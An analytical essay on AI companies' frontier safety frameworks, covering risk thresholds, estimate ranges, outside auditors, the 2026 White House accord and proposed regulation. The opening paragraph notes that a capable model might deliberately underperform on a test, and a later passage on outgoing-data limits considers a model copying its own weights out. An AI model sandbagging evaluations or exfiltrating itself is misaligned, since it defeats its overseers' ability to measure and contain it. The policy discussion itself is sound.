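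Collman and colleagues think companies misread their own tests. A test result is a minimum measure of what a model can do, because someone else may later get the model to do more, but the companies' frameworks tend to treat it as a maximum. To make the point, Collman and colleagues inserted missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, they changed Google DeepMind's description of safeguards for models that "pose risks" to safeguards for models that "{we assess to} pose risks". A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test. And a list of thresholds can miss a route to harm, because practical knowledge of biology, an exceptional ability to learn, or skill at planning and delegating might each be enough to create a dangerous pathogen.

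Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if only guesses, for the total risk, the reliability of the safeguards, the balance between false alarms and missed dangers, and the risk the company is willing to leave in place. Critics could then challenge the numbers. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate of the total risk to be too high to justify continuing, and suspect that companies avoid the calculation for that reason.

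Much of this criticism holds up. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored poorly on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management or may undermine it. Defenders of the frameworks replied to Campos that adopting them would make stricter rules easier to pass later. California and New York did later pass laws, but neither law defines what level of capability is dangerous. Campos also doubted that companies would become more ambitious over time. Less than three years after promising to pause, Anthropic dropped that promise, though it added regular reports on risk.

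The demand for a total figure is harder to support. Nobody can check within a human lifetime whether an estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe is right, and a company that has to publish one will be tempted to choose a low one. Danielsson had the same complaint about supervisors who asked banks for the loss expected once in a thousand years. But companies could test and correct figures for missed dangers and for the reliability of safeguards. They could also state how much risk they would accept, which is a decision that requires no measurement.

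### Better estimates or firm guarantees?

Campos also co-wrote Touzet and colleagues' paper, which sets out what the critics' alternative might look like. Policymakers would decide how much harm is tolerable. Developers would describe, step by step, how a model could lead to harm, then estimate the likelihood of each step and the size of the damage, and state their uncertainty. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the estimate with the policymakers' limit before allowing a release. Test scores would be an input to the estimate rather than the basis for the decision.

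Murray and colleagues' method would still give the regulator answers that can range from millions of dollars to billions. But Touzet and colleagues don't rely on estimates alone. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm requirements that apply regardless of the estimates. In banking, one such requirement is a cap on face value, which UBS mostly lacked.

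Firm guarantees are difficult for AI because nobody can prove what a trained model will do in every situation. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. But a proof needs an exact definition of what the system must never do, and nobody has one for helping someone build a biological weapon.

Guarantees are more practical for the computers that a model runs on. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, copying the weights out over the network would take 1,000 days, however capable the thief or the model. The guarantee fails if somebody bypasses the hardware or walks out with a disk. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data follow the same idea, but Karnofsky worries that they drew attention from other weaknesses, which is a risk with any narrow guarantee. Companies should still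 prefer firm limits where they can get them and use estimates only for dangers, such as misuse, where they can't.

### Earlier alarms and smaller steps

Setting a threshold below the dangerous level gives an AI company a margin for error, as Basel's multiplier did for banks. It also causes more false alarms, which Mengesha notes can damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

The margin also has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 on some scale and gain 10 points every four months, and the safeguards take a year to build. Work must start when a model reaches 70. If the pace of progress doubles, a threshold at 70 gives only six months' warning, so the threshold should move to 40. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, so any margin the company set before the acceleration may now give about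 half as much time. Companies would do better to define the margin in months and recalculate the threshold when the pace changes.

Smaller steps would reduce the reward for arguing about a single result. For an invented case, the table compares the yearly cost of safeguards under one threshold and under five.

| Test score | Cost with one threshold | Cost with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | None | None |
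| 80 to 89 | None | $20 million |
| 90 to 99 | None | $40 million |
| 100 to 109 | $100 million | $60 million |
| 110 to 119 | $100 million | $80 million |
| 120 or more | $100 million | $100 million |

A company that lowers its score from 101 to 99 saves $100 million with one threshold but $20 million with five steps. With five steps, even lowering it to 81 saves $40 million. The five steps also give some protection to a model that scores 95.

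But the company and its critics now have five thresholds to define and argue over, and staff lose the single target that made ASL-3 useful. Some safeguards also work poorly when only partly in place, because a thief needs just one unprotected way in. Access is easier to divide into steps, as OpenAI did with Astra by first giving the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### Publishing a range

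Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure when the evidence is poor. Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had given a range for the speed-up in the company's research instead of stating that the speed-up was below 2.

But ranges can make coordination harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players can pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster. When the players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand what is at stake.

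For example, ten players each pay 10 units into a fund to prevent a disaster in which each would lose 50. If everyone knows that preventing the disaster takes exactly 100, a player who keeps back one unit causes it and loses 50. If the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150 with equal probability, keeping back one unit raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is an expected loss of half a unit, so each player is better off keeping the unit.

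AI companies therefore need a single agreed threshold for action, even if they publish ranges for the evidence. A framework could require safeguards once the top of the range exceeds the threshold. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so this rule would have required safeguards without anyone deciding whether the true figure was above 2.

Companies would then be tempted to publish ranges that are too narrow. Outsiders could check by asking for forecasts of things they can observe within months, such as test scores or how long it takes somebody to break a safeguard. If the forecasts come with 90% ranges, about 18 out of 20 results should fall inside them. If the forecasts are independent and only 12 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because an accurate forecaster would do that badly less than once in 2,000 attempts. This would test the people who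 make the estimates, since nobody can test their estimate of a catastrophe.

### Reviewers who can see the evidence

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outside reviewer can help only if the company doesn't also choose what the reviewer sees.

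Under the White House accord on AI that they signed in September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have until 31 December to set up their own safety teams and engage outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

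Each company will hire its own auditor, so it could pick a lenient one. Anthropic has proposed a federal law to prevent this. The plan, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require every large developer to have at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. This would remove much of a company's influence over the result, but somebody would have to run the system and find enough qualified evaluators.

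A testing requirement can be almost meaningless if there are too few testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and CAISI has one team that needs a month to test each model. The team would test 12 models, and the companies could release the other eight without a finished test. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster than a new industry of private ones because there are so few leading companies.

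Reviewers with more access also learn more commercial secrets, so companies will want to redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's findings. Access also achieves little if nobody acts on what the reviewer finds, as when the London Whale trades breached risk limits.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object mainly to the companies' role in setting limits, and less to the quality of their numbers. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much to accept. He had worked on the atomic bomb and lived through the nuclear arms race, yet he proposed limiting anyone's yearly risk of death from nuclear power to about one in 10,000, roughly the risk of everyday life.

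Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this decision. They say these groups use a supposed race with China and "speculative" fears of extinction to justify faster adoption, especially by the armed forces, and that this weakens existing safety limits. Companies also borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) but give them weaker meanings, so a system can appear to meet a strict standard when it doesn't. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for dangerous uses, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

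Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest where AI enters a field that already has safety limits. A power station should not become more dangerous because its operators have bought new software. Their argument gives less guidance on a general-purpose chatbot, which has no accepted limit, so somebody must choose one. They also disagree sharply with Collman and colleagues, who think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence. But both groups object to companies deciding how much risk everyone else must bear.

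Amodei now accepts part of this objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Under this law, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

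The speed limit resembles a cap on face value because it relies less on a correct estimate of risk. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. If a new generation normally takes 120 days, this adds at most 12% to the development time, and less if staff can use the older model in the meantime. A 60-day wait would add as much as 50%, which would give reviewers far more time but also give any company outside the rule a larger advantage. Someone must still decide which models are "much more capable", though this is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

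Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that liability alone is enough. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it account for only part of the harm it might cause.

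Handing the decision to a government has drawbacks too. Officials know less about the models than the companies do, and laws change slowly. Legislators could limit the delay by deciding how much harm is tolerable and letting a technical agency translate that into capability thresholds, which it could revise as models change. The agency would still depend on the companies for much of its evidence, and companies would lobby it, as banks did when American regulators tried to introduce the new trading rules.

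Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Unless the law changes, the auditors the six companies are hiring will have to judge them largely by thresholds the companies wrote themselves.
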